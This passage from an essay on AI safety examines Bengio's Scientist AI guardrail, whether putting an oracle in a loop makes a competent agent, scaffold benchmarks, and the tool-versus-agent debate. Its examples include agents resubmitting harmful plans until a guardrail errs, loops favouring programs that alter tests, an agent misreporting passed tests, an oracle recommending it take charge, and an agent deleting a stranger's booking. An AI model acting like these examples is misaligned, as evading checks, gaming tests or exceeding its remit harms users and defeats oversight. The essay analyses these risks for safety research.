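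The formal definition uses symmetry. Let σ be a reversible reshuffling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities. For example, σ might swap heads and tails in every toss of a fair coin from tomorrow on. Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the reshuffled question. Then consequence-invariance means that, for every such σ,

- for a predictor, Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)
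- for a training loss J, J(Q) = J(σQ)
- for a training process ν, ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}).

The last line means that if training turns one predictor into another with some probability, it must turn the reshuffled version of the first into the reshuffled version of the second with the same probability. A loss that gave a bonus when the coin landed heads would break this rule, because swapping heads and tails would change the score. Bengio and colleagues require the property of the loss and the training process but not of every predictor produced during training, since a half-trained network will make lopsided mistakes.

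Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The probability of going up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is accurate, so accuracy alone would let a predictor steer the number. But swapping up and down is an allowed reshuffling, so an invariant predictor that forecasts a 70% chance of going up from +5 must forecast a 30% chance of going up from −5. It therefore can't steer the number to +10 from every starting point, because it would have to push upwards from both +5 and −5. It can steer the number to 0, because pushing inwards from both sides is symmetric. How much protection the definition gives depends on which symmetries the world has, and they leave that question open.

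### A guardrail for a software patch

The scaffold around the predictor includes a guardrail. People first choose a harmful event H. Before the scaffold releases an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate the probability of H if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It then compares the two on the scale of log-odds, where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)):

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold).

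If Δ is at least a chosen threshold α, the scaffold returns "noprediction". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor assigns a 55% probability to this and a 30% probability to harm resulting from the release of that figure, so the user gets no answer.

The same check can apply to an agent's actions, in which case an oracle supervises an agent. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and the scaffold compares these estimates with limits set in advance. Suppose the agent from the datelib example proposes to install version 3.0.0 on a company's live billing servers, and H is an outage of more than an hour. With invented probabilities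 and α = 1, the guardrail decides as follows:

| Proposed action | Probability of an outage | Δ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1% | 0 | (baseline) |
| Install on every server | 4% | 1.42 | Block |
| Install on one server first | 1.5% | 0.41 | Allow |

The agent can still make progress, but only by the safer route. In Lu and Bengio's version, the scaffold may request more checks or a person's approval instead of blocking the patch.

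The choice of scale has odd effects. At α = 1, the guardrail blocks an action that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to three in a million (Δ = 1.10) but allows one that raises it from 40% to 60% (Δ = 0.81). A designer would probably also want to limit the absolute probability of harm.

The rule also assumes that blocking an action is the cautious choice. If the patch closes a security hole but H covers only outages, the guardrail may block the patch and leave the hole open. If H also covers break-ins, doing nothing might carry an 8% risk and installing the patch a 4% risk, so the patch passes. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where doing nothing is risky need separate analysis, and that an agent needs a conservative default action.

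Choosing H is difficult even for small tasks. Lu and Bengio cite ABC News reports about an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent removed the person at the front of the queue, and it couldn't restore the reservation. A guardrail that checked only for harm to the user would have allowed this.

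Small risks can also add up. The guardrail would allow an agent to take ten actions that each raise the log-odds of an outage by 0.41. If these increases add, the log-odds rise by 4.1 and the probability of an outage goes from 1% to about 38%. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that a perfect predictor with this guardrail would keep the total risk over a whole deployment below a limit, A_safe.

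### The bound on dangerous predictors

The guardrail fails if the predictor underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with never answering. Because the posterior determines how much the log-odds rise, a predictor that calls a chemical safe is not dangerous in this sense if nothing in the data suggests that the chemical is poisonous, even if it does poison people.

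Before training, the network starts with random weights. Imagine sorting all the possible starting networks into narrow bands by their training loss, so that the networks in each band are about equally far from the posterior overall. Some fraction of each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training may raise the fraction in a band, and C_bad is a limit on the factor by which it does so, in any band and at any step. The theorem is

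P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. At any step, the probability of a dangerous predictor is an average of the dangerous fractions in the different bands, and none of these fractions exceeds C_bad × R_shell. With three bands and invented numbers, it works like this:

| Loss | Dangerous fraction before training | Factor by which training raises it | Probability that training is in this band |
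|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10⁻¹² | 1 | 0% |
| Medium | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 10% |
| Low | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 | 90% |

Here R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and C_bad is 1,000, so the bound is one in a million. The actual probability is 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.9 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in ten million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1. No probability can be higher than 1, so the bound rules nothing out whenever C_bad is at least 1/R_shell.

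Training could therefore produce a dangerous predictor even if such predictors are rare beforehand. In his talk, Bengio used Go to show how rare successful goal-seeking is among random policies. If only one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about a hundred moves, random play finds a winning sequence with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰. But developers have trained programs that win at Go, because a reward for winning guides the search. Consequence-invariance is supposed to remove any such guide towards dangerous predictors. It excludes direct rewards for causing H, but C_bad could still be large if dangerous predictors shared some feature that training favours for other reasons.

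The argument that R_shell is small relies on harm needing many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that supervises a mental-health chatbot, where the harm needs 100 wrongly approved replies to each of 100 users. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure only gives a sense of scale. But if the predictor has a single blind spot for slow manipulation, all 10,000 mistakes may follow from it, and their joint probability is then that of the blind spot, perhaps 1%.

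An appendix gives a geometric version. Treat a predictor's deviation from the posterior as an arrow in a space of d dimensions, of which m affect the harm. In the simplest case the arrow points in a random direction, and on average a share m/d of its squared length lies in the harmful dimensions. If the predictor is dangerous only when this share reaches some higher value v, the probability is at most

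exp(−(d/2) × [v log(v/(m/d)) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − m/d))]).

With invented values of d = 10,000, m = 100 and v = 5%, this is about 10⁻⁹⁰. But if a network's mistakes really vary in only 200 independent ways, and 100 of them affect the harm, the average share is 50%, far above the 5% needed, and dangerous predictors are common. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors can become far less rare if harmful deviations line up with directions in which the loss hardly changes.

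### Which assumptions need testing

The theorem is simple algebra, so the case for safety depends mostly on C_bad and R_shell being small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Testers could search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. Low-loss networks are also hard to sample, because random weights almost never produce a low loss. For C_bad, Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether anything visible to the training process, such as gradient size, helps predict which networks belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group.

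The argument for accuracy also assumes that the dataset contains enough information, that nobody selected it to cause a particular effect, and that a statement keeps its ordinary meaning when the predictor uses it as a latent variable. Bengio chose the last of these when asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. He had arguments that the meanings shouldn't drift, but he couldn't completely rule out drift. His group's proposed tests include asking the same question in several wordings and languages, and comparing answers about "X" with answers about "someone said X".

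The 2026 paper proposes these tests but reports no experiments. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the evaluation of each component as work in progress. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chip company Nvidia to train and evaluate the core components at scale. For now, Scientist AI is a design with a mathematical argument, and its key numbers are unknown.

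### Objections and replies

One objection is that training might produce an inner optimiser, a search process inside the network with its own goal. It might give accurate answers until a false one would serve that goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor could cause serious harm only by making a coordinated set of mistakes about safety, and that the bound covers these whether they come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary error. The training loss also penalises these mistakes.

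The penalty may be very small, though. Suppose questions about safety carry 1% of the weight in training, and the predictor gives false reassurance on one in a thousand of them. Those answers carry a hundred-thousandth of the total weight, so the predictor's loss may be almost the same as an honest predictor's. In that case the reply depends on R_shell and C_bad after all. The reply also covers only harms that take many mistakes or very large ones, and the theorem does not rule out a single ordinary false answer that leads to disaster.

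Another objection is that a network may contain information that its outputs don't reveal. AI researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Part of the reply is that the Explainer has to give reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor's probabilities for those statements are used to compute the answer. If a plausible explanation doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities should be inconsistent, which the training loss penalises. Bengio and colleagues concede that this works only for what the network can put into words. An inner optimiser's plans could be encoded in a form that never appears in an explanation.

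Bengio answered in the talk that safety doesn't require a full solution. The predictor may fail to report something it has learned, but people should be able to trust it when it is highly confident. His group formalizes this requirement with a tolerance ρ. For ρ = 10%, the predictor fails if it assigns a statement a probability above 95% while the posterior assigns it less than 90%, or if it makes the same kind of error near zero. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, assuming that the predictor converges to the posterior on the kinds of questions people will ask. The predictor can still give overconfident answers to rare questions.

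Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so confidence near 0% or 100% is of limited use here. Bengio proposed asking instead whether the probability of harm falls within a given range. It may be uncertain whether a patch will cause an outage, but the statement "the posterior probability of an outage is between 1% and 2%" is either true or false, given the data. A predictor with enough computing power could learn to answer this kind of question reliably. If it remains unsure that the risk is below the limit, the guardrail should block the action.

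Finite data and computing power are a problem for the whole approach. Bengio and colleagues reply that approximation errors call for wider safety margins and more frequent refusals, but don't give the predictor a reason to influence the world. This seems right about hidden goals, but it doesn't help when the data fail to reveal a hazard, because then even the perfect posterior underestimates the hazard.

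The data and computing power this approach would need are harder to assess. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualised data keep all the information in the original text, so a good enough predictor could also predict the next word like an ordinary language model, using the same data and computing power. They present this as a requirement for future engineering and have not tested it. Running the guardrail would also take computing power. If an agent takes 500 actions, and the system averages over 20 sets of explanations both with and without each action, it has to evaluate 20,000 sets.

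A related worry is that agents that can run experiments and look things up will outcompete a system that never acts. The reply is that the scaffold can do both under written rules, while the predictor only uses the results. A model that chooses which tools to use may be rewarded for improving the predictions, but not for its effects on the world.

### The agent behind the guardrail

The proof covers only the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the proof does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. The software patch comes from a larger system of this kind. The agent that proposes it may be an ordinary language model trained with rewards for results, and the theorem does not limit what that agent will try.

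This matters because an agent can choose which questions the predictor has to answer. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one in a thousand harmful actions, and an agent keeps submitting different versions of a harmful plan. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 versions gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that had learned where the predictor makes mistakes would need fewer attempts. Bengio and colleagues exclude such adversarial questions from their analysis. In his talk, Bengio said that developers would also have to design agents that don't exploit weaknesses in the guardrail.

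Lu and Bengio therefore make the predictor one of several layers of control. Separate software limits the agent's permissions, independent checks verify its targets, and people approve the most serious actions. They also propose a silent monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel. The monitor never writes to storage the agent can reach, and it reports to people by a separate route. An agent that behaves well only under observation would therefore have less evidence of whether it is being watched.

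## Is turning an oracle into an agent trivial?

Even if Bengio and colleagues succeed in training a predictor without goals, somebody could still put it in a loop and use it to act. People often call this step trivial, which may mean any of three things:

- The code is easy to write.
- The resulting agent is competent.
- The agent keeps the safety properties of the model inside it.

Someone could write the code that turns an oracle into an agent in an afternoon and get an agent that never finishes a task. They could also get a competent agent that does harm even though every answer from the oracle was accurate.

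### A working agent in a hundred lines

The loop that updated the datelib package took eight lines of pseudocode, and real agent loops can be almost as simple. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, builds a working agent in about 60 lines of Python. The team's published version, mini-swe-agent, has about 100 lines for the agent itself and a few more to connect it to a model and a computer. Its only tool is bash, the standard command line. Every step adds to a single history, and the model receives exactly that history at the next step.

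With a good model, this program solves over 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. The problems are public, so newer models may have been trained on some of the solutions. SWE-bench now runs every model in this loop for its default ranking.

The method also works outside programming. O'Reilly's *How to Build a General-Purpose AI Agent in 131 Lines of Python* points out that an agent that can write code can do many things people don't think of as coding, and can extend itself to do more. So the code is trivial, provided that someone has already trained the model it calls.

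### What AutoGPT lacked

In March 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed in a goal, and the program prompted the model to split it into tasks, carried out the model's commands and saved notes for later. AutoGPT became famous within weeks, but it often repeated the same steps, lost track of what it had done or drifted from the goal.

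Builders first tried to fix such problems with better scaffolds. The mini-SWE-agent team put a lot of work into special tools and interfaces for its 2024 agent, then found a year later that more capable models no longer needed most of them. By then developers were also training models inside loops and rewarding them for finishing tasks that took many tool calls. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes part of the result, models trained to write private reasoning before each reply or tool call. The reasoning stays in the history, and the system summarises conversations that grow too long.

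So the agents that work well today are not oracles in a loop, because training that rewarded results over many steps had made their models more agentic before anyone wrote the hundred lines. GPT-4 was probably closer to an oracle, although OpenAI had trained it on people's ratings. But it was also a weaker model, so we can't tell from AutoGPT's failure whether GPT-4 lacked practice with tools or just ability.

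A cleaner test would put two equally knowledgeable models in the same loop, one trained only to predict and the other also trained with rewards for results. Researchers have mostly compared different scaffolds around models that already had both kinds of training.

### How much the scaffold adds

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares commercial scaffolds with simpler ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally uses two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

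METR ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. It also ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR's tasks run without a user, but both companies designed their products mainly for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

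Other researchers also found that elaborate scaffolds add little. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested Opus 4.7 on 82 research tasks in three scaffolds. It succeeded on 68.3% with mini-SWE-agent, 64.6% with the more elaborate Hermes Agent and 62.2% with Claude Code. The gap between first and last is only five tasks, so the order could easily change in another test. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the same model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

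Some gaps are much larger. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covers a benchmark in which agents have to reproduce results from scientific papers. Before the team corrected some grading errors, four Anthropic models scored as follows:

| Model | CORE-Agent (the team's scaffold) | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
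| Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, in CORE-Agent but much better in Claude Code. The team wasn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The first explanation would fit Raschka's remark in *Components of A Coding Agent* that some training for a particular scaffold usually helps.

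In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered the prediction that better models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the prediction failed. He tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model ran in ReAct, in a scaffold with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and in one that wrote a whole plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold ranged from 6 to 20 points. After Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, the gap for Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, rose to 28 points.

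Part of that gap may come from the tools, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the explicit planning steps may have replaced reasoning the models would normally do themselves.

### Two harnesses for one game

The most striking scaffold gap so far comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for the same model in two harnesses ("harness" is another word for scaffold). The Standard harness has the same minimal interface for every company's models, and the model decides which written notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps OpenAI's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC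 Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations. Scores depended on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The main comparison is between the best score in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%. The second run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

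OpenAI had looked into the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

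The harness restored a kind of memory that OpenAI's models learn to use in training. It didn't teach Astra to play, since both columns of the table come from the same network. Such a large gap shows that a test in an unsuitable scaffold can badly underestimate a model. It doesn't show that a good scaffold would make every model competent, least of all a pure predictor that has never practised using its own notes.

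Changing the model also makes a large difference. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which combines the effects of the model and the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

ARC Prize defends its plain harness as the fair way to compare companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It now publishes both kinds of score. Outside developers also claim large gains. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Anthropic's Opus 5 in the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%, but Strands was testing its own product.

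The harness with readable notes did much worse, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to monitor agents through their notes. But the comparison doesn't show that memory has to be unreadable to be useful, because the Provider Adapter both kept more of the reasoning and hid it from ARC Prize. OpenAI could in principle keep the same reasoning and let others read it.

The competence claim is therefore true of the models companies now sell. It remains untested for the oracles safety researchers want to build, because these comparisons used models already trained to act.

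### What changes when answers build on each other

Even if an honest predictor works well in a loop, its safety properties apply only to single answers, and the proof for Scientist AI doesn't cover larger systems built on the predictor. A loop adds feedback, and often memory and search, each of which can produce behaviour that no single answer would reveal.

With feedback, the oracle's earlier answers become part of its next question. Suppose an oracle repeatedly predicts what a certain engineer would do next, and a loop carries out each prediction. At some point the oracle predicts that the engineer will edit a failing test instead of fixing the fault, because engineers sometimes do. The edit is now in the history, so the next question is about an engineer who edits failing tests, and who is therefore more likely than most to report that everything passed. The agent can become steadily less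 honest even if every prediction is accurate.

Memory lets a model continue a plan from one answer to the next. An oracle that starts afresh with every question can describe a ten-step plan, but it needs something like a file of notes to check tomorrow whether step four worked. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra recorded object positions, unfinished plans and ordered lists of moves in a compact notation of its own. A model with notes may also stick to a bad plan. METR saw Opus 4.5 in Claude Code write a four-step plan, discover at the last step that the solution was poor, and submit it anyway.

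Memory also weakens one of the protections for oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke required that each reward cover only one answer, so that an oracle gains nothing by sending a dangerous message in harmless pieces. If the loop saves each answer for the next question and someone later rewards the finished job, the pieces can combine into the full message, and the oracle can gain from sending them.

Search can be the most direct way to make an agent, because it selects outputs for their results without any further training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oracle proposes programs to solve a problem, and that 1% of its proposals cheat, for example by altering the tests. A cheating program passes the tests 90% of the time. If a person takes one proposal at random, the risk of getting a cheat is 1%. If a loop instead keeps asking until a program passes, and honest programs pass with probability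 h, the probability that the winner is a cheat is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × h).

| Chance that an honest program passes | Chance that the winner cheats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90.1% |

The oracle is the same in every row, and nothing has rewarded it for cheating. The loop keeps whatever passes the test, and on hard problems most of what passes is cheating. A better test would help, but the people who wrote the loop would have to know which kinds of cheating to look for.

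An oracle that searches over plans can also recommend putting itself in charge. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that looks for the best way to reach a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer and faster than anything else the owner has, so the best plan may be to put the tool in charge. If the loop automatically carries out the plan the oracle rates highest, the oracle becomes an agent.

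The experimental evidence is more reassuring about simple loops, but it covers only short questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models for bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). It compared direct answers with answers produced through three scaffolds, scoring 60,112 responses in total. ReAct and a scaffold with several cooperating agents each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question between several copies of the model and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

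Most of these copies never saw the multiple-choice options, because the scaffold dropped them when it split the question. That probably explains much of the fall, since the same models scored quite differently on multiple-choice and open versions of a question. The averages also hide how much the effect of scaffolding varied between models, which tests of the bare models alone would not have shown either. With map-reduce, the sycophancy score of Opus 4.6 got worse by 16.8 points and that of Meta's Llama 4 improved by 18.8.

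### Agents that nobody meant to build

In the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Raymond Douglas claimed that people can easily build an agent out of an oracle by accident. He thought this could happen as soon as the oracle's outputs affect the world through a consistent causal process, even without feedback. He agreed that people can choose to create agents, but wasn't sure they can easily choose not to.

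A company might have an oracle that lists each night the ten servers most likely to fail. An engineer, tired of restarting them by hand, writes a script that restarts every server on the list. Another engineer adds the next day's failures to the oracle's data. A manager then compares three versions of the oracle and keeps the one that led to the fewest server failures. The company is now selecting the oracle's outputs for their effect on its servers, even though nobody set out to build an agent.

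Without the manager's choice, Douglas's claim is harder to defend. The script makes the list cause restarts, but the list is still only a forecast of which servers are likely to fail. The list would be the same if the script used it differently, except where restarts affect whether the forecasts come true. This is MacDermott's distinction between having effects and steering towards them.

Douglas's claim is stronger when the question asks for a successful action. A script that sends the oracle the question "Which command would best prevent failures tonight?" and runs the answer steers the servers from the first night, without any feedback. The two scripts differ by one line of text, which an engineer could easily change without thinking of it as a safety decision.

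### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on tools

Karnofsky's 2012 case for tool AI depended on developers having a choice about whether to turn a tool into an agent. In a passage quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argued that Google Maps has no overall quantity to maximise, so it would not trick a driver into taking a particular route. He thought almost all software worked this way. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could act as an agent and speak its best answer, or as a tool and show a list of candidates with their scores. Karnofsky thought that a tool with general intelligence would be very useful and much safer than an agent, and that it should be the default picture of how such systems will work.

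In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky called Karnofsky's proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", a term that emphasizes the planning behind the display. He objected that nobody knew how to build and run even this kind of oracle safely.

*Tools versus agents* illustrates the difficulty with an example in which someone asks a tool how to prevent human suffering. The tool finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool shows both to the person, who rejects the murderous one.

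This works because the flaw is obvious, but a real plan might have thousands of steps and millions of consequences, and the tool has to select which ones to mention. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Stuart Armstrong's point that the summary may leave out a downside that matters to people, or present the plan in the most attractive light. Karnofsky's second step, showing the result in a user-friendly way, therefore requires much of the knowledge of human values that he hoped to do without.

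Karnofsky seems right that programmers can often separate planning from acting, but this also means they can put the two back together. If a system already produces plans that work, the tool version differs from the agent version by one function call, so the tool's safety depends on people continuing to read the plans.

### Two reasons to prefer agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, argues that people will go beyond tool AIs and build agents. Its economic argument and its argument about intelligence have different implications for whether turning an oracle into an agent is trivial.

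The economic argument is that users want results and people slow things down. Suppose an agent takes nine minutes to update a package and a person takes one minute to approve the change. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If a better model does the work in ten seconds, the job takes 70 seconds with approval and 10 without, so removing the person makes it seven times as fast. Gwern points out that in high-frequency trading, a firm whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay can at most double its speed by improving the algorithm.

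People may not add much accuracy. In advanced chess, players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games.

Developers have largely behaved as this argument predicts. OpenAI's July 2026 post describes retained reasoning and compaction as standard in ChatGPT and Codex, and mini-SWE-agent's makers list Meta, Nvidia and IBM among its users. But METR noted in February that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check the agent's work. These examples give little evidence of how often companies let agents run unattended.

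Gwern also argues that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent, even at answering questions. Suppose a system has to find the point between 0 and 1 where a label changes from "safe" to "unsafe". If it learns from random examples, it needs roughly 1,000 of them to find the point to within 0.001. If it can choose which point to test, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, which takes about 10 tests. In general, the number of examples can fall from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), where ε is the error allowed.

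Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer. He assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof compares the best possible systems, so a developer with a fixed budget can't use it to decide which kind to train.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a better test because it had both kinds of training. It first learned to predict human moves, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and learning from wins and losses. It is less clear how much each kind of training contributes to language models, since much of their general knowledge comes from predicting a fixed body of text.

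Gwern uses "action" broadly. His examples include a network deciding which part of an image to examine and an algorithm choosing its next training example. These choices can improve predictions without selecting anything for its effects on the world, so a developer could allow them and still have an oracle. Bengio and colleagues plan to let a scaffold run experiments under written rules. Gwern's argument is strongest against oracles in tasks like Go, where a system has to learn from the results of its own moves.

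The intelligence argument also counts against the idea that a loop is enough. If learning from actions adds a lot of ability, an oracle in a loop will be a weaker agent than a system trained that way from the start. The economic argument holds either way, because a company that wants an agent can pay for the training as well as the loop.

### The barrier that an oracle leaves

Steven Byrnes responded to the argument about competition in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019). He assumed that researchers could build safe and capable oracles, and asked whether society should stop there. He argued that people will always be tempted to build something more powerful and less safe, so at some point they will have to agree not to. Oracles might be a good place to stop, he suggested, because they could help develop technology and advise on how to make safe agents.

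One of Byrnes's reasons was that a safe agent is only a small change away from a dangerous one. Suppose a company builds an agent that asks permission before every important action. A rogue employee could delete the permission check. If the company had only an oracle, the employee would have more work to do. Byrnes thought this technological barrier was "probably not that high", but higher than the alternatives. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

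How hard it is for the employee to turn an oracle into an agent depends on whether adding a loop is enough to make it a competent one. If it is, the employee needs about a hundred lines of Python, which is hardly more work than deleting a permission check. If competence also requires training on outcomes, the employee needs the network's weights, a large set of tasks with rewards, and enough computing power to train on them, and colleagues are much more likely to notice.

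The models that companies now sell no longer have the barrier, because their developers have already done this training. A predictor like Scientist AI might still have one, but nobody has tested this by putting such a system in a loop. An oracle could also help people overcome the barrier. Byrnes suggested asking an oracle how to build a safe agent, but a rogue employee could also use it to build an unsafe one.

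*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* objects more broadly that once people can build aligned general AI, they can probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents, whether or not the original system had tools as components. Restricting one oracle doesn't help much if its makers have published everything needed to train an agent. The objection seems weaker against Byrnes's case if oracles and agents are trained by different methods, as Bengio and colleagues intend, but much of the data, hardware and engineering would still carry over.

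Byrnes thought it even more important to have a simple rule, which outside auditors could check, that a general AI may only put pixels on a screen. This is much clearer than a rule that agents must have a "low enough" impact. But the outer loop is a separate program. If it reads the screen and types commands into another computer, the oracle still follows the rule because it only displays pixels, so the auditors would also have to inspect whatever reads the screen.

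## The argument that a loop makes reasoning visible and steerable

Putting an oracle in a loop can turn accurate answers into harmful behaviour. But a loop also breaks a long task into short steps and passes text between them, and in 2022 and 2023 several researchers argued that this makes it an unusually safe way to build an agent. The alternative they had in mind was end-to-end training, in which developers reward a whole system for its final results and accept whatever internal form its plans take. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

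1. The model inside the loop is too weak to plan anything very dangerous in a single step.
2. Plans, sub-goals and memories therefore have to pass from one step to the next as text.
3. The text means what it appears to mean.
4. People, or programs working for them, can read the text and change it before the agent acts on it.
5. At equal capability, an agent built this way is therefore safer than one trained end to end.

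The conclusion only compares two kinds of agent. It could be true even if both are dangerous and an oracle would be safer than either.

### Three sources of agency

A model that has only learned to predict text is not much of an agent, so the agency of a system built around it must come from somewhere. In 2023 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt listed three possible sources:

- **Imitation.** The model predicts what some person or character in its training data would do next.
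- **Selection.** Developers train the model further and keep the versions that perform best on a task, which may favour agency because agency helps with most tasks.
- **The scaffold.** A prompt gives the model a goal and asks for a plan, and ordinary code turns the parts of the plan into new prompts.

Cotton-Barratt thought agency from imitation was mostly a side issue, since a model is unlikely to imitate an especially competent agent unless someone tries hard to make it do so. He worried about agency from selection, because nobody would really understand the resulting agent's goals. He preferred agency that comes from the scaffold, because people then have "read-access" to everything the system writes down as it thinks and "write-access" to its goals, which are sentences the scaffold passes around. They still can't read the process that produces each sentence, but he thought this process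 might be much less like an agent.

Most real systems mix these sources of agency. Cotton-Barratt warned that if selection supplies the top-level agency, the system may have an incentive to misrepresent its thoughts, so people can trust the text less. He therefore suggested training models to answer local questions truthfully and helpfully, but not to be effective at large tasks in the world.

Cotton-Barratt was also wary of selecting scaffolds too intensively. Suppose a company generates 10,000 prompts for a sales agent and keeps the one that sells the most. The winning prompt may still begin with "help the customer", but an odd phrase further down may lead the model to push people into contracts they don't understand. The agent's real goal then appears nowhere in its messages. He thought it was probably fine to compare scaffolds on a wide variety of tasks, since this is less likely to select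 for any particular goal.

The coding agents that companies now sell don't meet his standard, because developers have rewarded the models inside them for finishing long tasks.

### Stopping points in the package update

In the datelib example, the loop took each reply from the model and immediately ran any tool call in it. One extra line gives an overseer a chance to step in:

```
reply = model(history)
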